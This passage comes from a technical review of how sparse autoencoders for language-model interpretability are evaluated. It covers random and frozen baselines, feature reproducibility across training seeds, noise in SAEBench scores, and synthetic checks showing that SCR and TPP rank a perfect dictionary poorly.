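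Their own explanation is that SAEs may learn "lazily", by making small adjustments to random directions instead of finding new ones. One ordinary JumpReLU SAE reached an explained variance of 0.80 after 5% of training, when most of its decoder directions were still close to where they started, and finished at 0.86. This fits their explanation, although an SAE might learn its most distinctive directions while gaining those last few percentage points of explained variance.

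An experiment in Chanin's audit of SAEBench helps to interpret the frozen-decoder results. Chanin took a trained SAE for Gemma 2 2B and shuffled its decoder, so that each latent fired as before but added some other latent's direction to the reconstruction. He also built an SAE with random weights throughout and the same L0:

| SAE | Probing, five latents | Automated interpretability | SCR | RAVEL |
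|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0.70 |
| Decoder shuffled | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.00 | 0.29 |
| Random weights | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.00 | 0.29 |

Probing and interpretability scores depend only on when latents fire, so shuffling the decoder doesn't change them, even though the SAE no longer describes the activations. Freezing the decoder can affect these scores only by changing what the encoder learns. Freezing the encoder is a harder test of both scores, and it left about 60% of the fully trained SAE's lead over chance on single-latent probing. Some of that comes from having so many latents to choose from, since a few of 73,728 random latents will correlate with almost any label.

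The fully random SAE scored lower on every test, so the benchmark is enough to identify an SAE that has learned nothing, but it is less reliable for identifying one that has learned only half of what it should.

The editing test is even less informative at the other two sites, a later layer of Gemma and the middle of Llama 3 8B, where every SAE scored between 0.48 and 0.53. One frozen SAE on Llama failed completely, with an explained variance of 0 and a probing accuracy of 0.50, but it still scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE. Half of the score is for preserving other facts, so an edit that did nothing would get about 0.5. The trained and frozen SAEs probably score about the same at these sites because none of them can edit the facts.

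Korznikov and colleagues suggest that anyone proposing a new kind of SAE should also train the three frozen versions and report the gap on each metric. This seems sensible, even if "match" is too strong a word for their results. If a new SAE raises the single-latent probing score from 0.69 to 0.72, that gain is no larger than the one full training achieved over a random decoder.

### Training the same SAE twice

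Two SAEs that score equally well may have learned different latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the initial weights. They paired the latents of the two SAEs, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each pairing.

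SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their latents. SAEs with 33,000 latents trained on the much smaller Pythia-160M shared 42%, and about 35% of the latents in one of these SAEs were missing from all eight of the others. Wider SAEs shared less, and longer training increased the overlap.

Unshared latents tended to be harder to explain, but some were clear. One fired on abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its explanation scored 0.87. The latent paired with it in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and fired on fragments of longer words. A single SAE therefore misses concepts that another training run would have found. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is one useful way to divide up the activations, not a list of the features the model uses.

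The SAE's design also matters. On GPT-2, ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty shared more latents than TopK SAEs did, although TopK has the better trade-off curve. TopK SAEs had been more consistent on the small synthetic problem that Song and colleagues used, but that result did not carry over to GPT-2.

A larger study suggests the instability is less serious. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and found that, on average, a latent had a close match in 75% of the other SAEs. This is not directly comparable with the 30%, because the model and SAEs were smaller and only the decoder directions had to match.

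Most latents reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group reappeared in almost none. These unstable latents fired less than half as often as the stable ones. Removing them harmed the reconstruction far less, even when the team removed four unstable latents for every stable one to make up for the difference in firing rates. Fragments of words came up in 39% of their automatic explanations, compared with 11% for stable latents.

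As a group, though, the unstable latents occupied much the same region of activation space in every run, so they weren't just noise. But each SAE divided that region up differently. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this in synthetic data, where SAEs found the region containing certain true features but not the individual features. If a language model stores the days of the week in a circle, for instance, many different sets of directions could describe that circle about equally well.

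The team then built a new SAE from latents that recurred across runs. It explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary TopK SAE and was competitive with it on SAEBench, so a large gain in reproducibility made little difference to the benchmark scores. But reproducible latents can still be wrong. Absorption and hedging lower the loss regardless of the seed, so we should expect SAEs to repeat those mistakes across runs.

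### Rescoring the same SAE

Chanin audited six SAEBench tests: automated interpretability, RAVEL, SCR, TPP, the original sparse-probing test, and a newer version of it that uses the 113 datasets collected by Kantamneni and colleagues. He began by scoring one SAE from Gemma Scope five times, with a different random seed for the test each time. Any variation in the results had to come from the test itself:

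| Score | Mean | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Probing on 113 datasets, five latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Original probing, one latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 10 latents | 0.025 | 0.010 | 0.039 |

The last column shows how far apart two SAEs must be, when each has been scored once, before the difference is significant at the 95% level. If *s* is the standard deviation, it is

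$$2.78 \times \sqrt{2} \times s \approx 3.93\,s$$

The factor of √2 accounts for noise in both scores, and the factor of 2.78 accounts for estimating *s* from only five runs. For TPP, the smallest reliable difference is larger than the score itself. Chanin treats zeroing 10 latents as the standard setting for SCR and TPP. SAEBench's main results used 20, but TPP was about as noisy with 20.

Noise alone wouldn't reverse the larger differences in SAEBench, such as the Matryoshka SAEs' lead on SCR. It matters more whether a higher SCR score means a better SAE.

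### Scores during training

An SAE should get better as it trains, so a score that falls during training looks suspicious. Chanin trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens each and scored them 28 times during training. Probing, interpretability and the main RAVEL score rose. TPP rose when the test zeroed 10 latents but fell for all four SAEs when it zeroed 50 or more. SCR fell for both BatchTopK SAEs at every setting, including the standard one, where the score of one SAE fell by 0.065 per billion tokens.

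This contradicts a 2024 check by the developers of SCR and TPP, in which both scores rose on average during training. The new result isn't conclusive by itself, because an SAE can get worse in some ways as it trains. Paulo and Belrose note that longer training increases absorption, for example, which could make a concept harder to remove. Still, someone who used SCR to decide when to stop training a BatchTopK SAE would stop very early.

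Chanin also tested whether the scores could separate SAEs that differ only slightly, which is what researchers usually need when they improve a design. He trained Matryoshka SAEs with four different numbers of nested dictionaries, using three seeds for each. For each of 34 metrics, he calculated how much of the variation came from the number of dictionaries and how much from the seed or when the SAE was scored.

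Only seven metrics had a clear signal, meaning the setting accounted for more than 20% of the variation. Four came from SAEBench's basic group, which covers reconstruction and the share of latents that are alive. The other three were RAVEL, probing on the 113 datasets with one latent, and the same probing with five. On nine metrics, including SCR and TPP at their standard settings, each seed produced a different winner.

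The count of seven out of 34 is hard to interpret, partly because many of the 34 metrics are the same test at different settings (SCR and TPP account for 14). The four kinds of SAE may also have been about equally good, in which case a metric that showed no difference was right. Nobody can rule this out on a language model.

Reconstruction error separated the SAEs more cleanly than any test of the latents did, both here and among the four very different SAEs. That helps explain why researchers have kept using it. But a precise score can still rank worse SAEs above better ones, as reconstruction error did on SynthSAEBench.

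### A perfect dictionary in twelfth place

To find out whether the scores measure the right thing, Chanin built versions of the probing, SCR and TPP tests for SynthSAEBench. The probing tasks, for instance, ask whether a given true feature is active, or whether a combination of two or three features is. He trained 35 SAEs of five designs and compared their ranking on each test with their ranking on the two measures of true quality, MCC for directions and F1 for firing. A correlation of 1 means the same order, and −1 means the reverse:

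| Test | Latents used | Correlation with MCC | Correlation with F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing, single features | 1 | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| Probing, single features | 16 | 0.49 | −0.22 |
| Probing, combinations of features | 16 | 0.87 | 0.51 |
| TPP | 10 | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP | 500 | 0.60 | −0.49 |
| SCR | 10 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| SCR | 500 | −0.64 | −0.42 |

Probing did best. TPP scores at the standard setting were unrelated to the quality of the directions and correlated negatively with the quality of the firing. TPP also tracked MCC better on features for which the SAEs had no latents than on features with latents, although the features without latents were meant to be a negative control.

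Chanin also scored a perfect SAE, with the true directions and the true activity. On SCR with 10 latents, 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher than the perfect one. SCR's correlation of 0.65 seems acceptable despite this because it covers only the trained SAEs, which are all far from perfect.

One possible reason is that a perfect SAE needs only one or two latents for the unwanted feature, while the test zeroes 10. The others would belong to other features, so zeroing them might damage the classifier. The damage would be smaller for an SAE that spread the unwanted feature over all 10 latents. This would also fit the reversal at 500 latents, where better SAEs scored lower.

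Chanin recommends that researchers stop using SCR and TPP. The evidence against TPP is strong at the standard setting, where it is noisy and unrelated to MCC. The case against SCR is less clear, because its noise is moderate and it tracks quality among imperfect SAEs. However, SCR ranks a perfect SAE twelfth, which makes it a poor target for people trying to build one.

### Why probing held up best

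The probing test with 113 datasets was among the most repeatable scores, rose during training, and separated very different SAEs better than any other test of the latents. Much of this advantage comes from the number of datasets, because the original test uses only five and one unlucky sample can shift the average. With a single latent, the standard deviation between runs was 0.009 for the original and 0.001 for the larger version. The larger version also uses cross-validation to choose the penalty strength for each probe, so the result depends less on how the researcher sets up the training.

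Even this test can give better and worse SAEs nearly the same score. On the synthetic data, probes with 16 latents identified single features with over 99% accuracy for almost every trained SAE, although the SAEs' MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Sixteen imperfect latents are apparently enough to compensate for one another's errors. Probes with a single latent can show larger differences between SAEs, but on similar SAEs in a language model the signal was still weak.

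SAE probes failed to beat ordinary linear probes on these same datasets, so a test can rank SAEs reliably even on a task that doesn't require one.

### What a synthetic check can certify

Failing a synthetic check is more informative than passing one. If a metric scores flawed SAEs above a perfect one when every feature is a direction and the labels are exact, there is little reason to trust it where neither is guaranteed. But the results depend on the synthetic data. When Chanin changed how often the features fired or how much their strengths varied, the correlation between SCR and MCC ranged from −0.10 to 0.90. Those figures are rough because he used only five trained SAEs for each variation, and nobody knows which variation a language model most resembles.

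Passing this check shows that the procedure can work. In the synthetic tasks, each label is a true feature or a simple combination of them, so better directions tend to make better detectors. But the check can't show that any of the 113 real datasets has labels like that. Where the labels don't match the model's own concepts, as may be true of "living room", an SAE could score lower because it recovered those concepts correctly.

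The two measures of true quality can also disagree, because only F1 depends on when latents fire. Chanin counted a metric as valid if it tracked either measure. Probing meets that standard, but when it used 16 latents to detect single features, it gave slightly higher scores to SAEs whose latents fired at the wrong times.

Researchers couldn't use the synthetic test on automated interpretability or RAVEL, because an artificial feature has no meaning for a language model to describe, and synthetic activations don't belong to a model whose answers could change. Null tests are still possible for automated interpretability, but the results are mixed. Chanin's random SAE scored 0.69, about what a judge would get by always answering "no", and the trained one scored 0.79. Yet SAEs on Heap and colleagues' random networks scored about as well as SAEs on trained networks. For editing, researchers could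 use tasks where they can compute the correct result of every edit, like the one Makelov and colleagues studied in GPT-2 Small.
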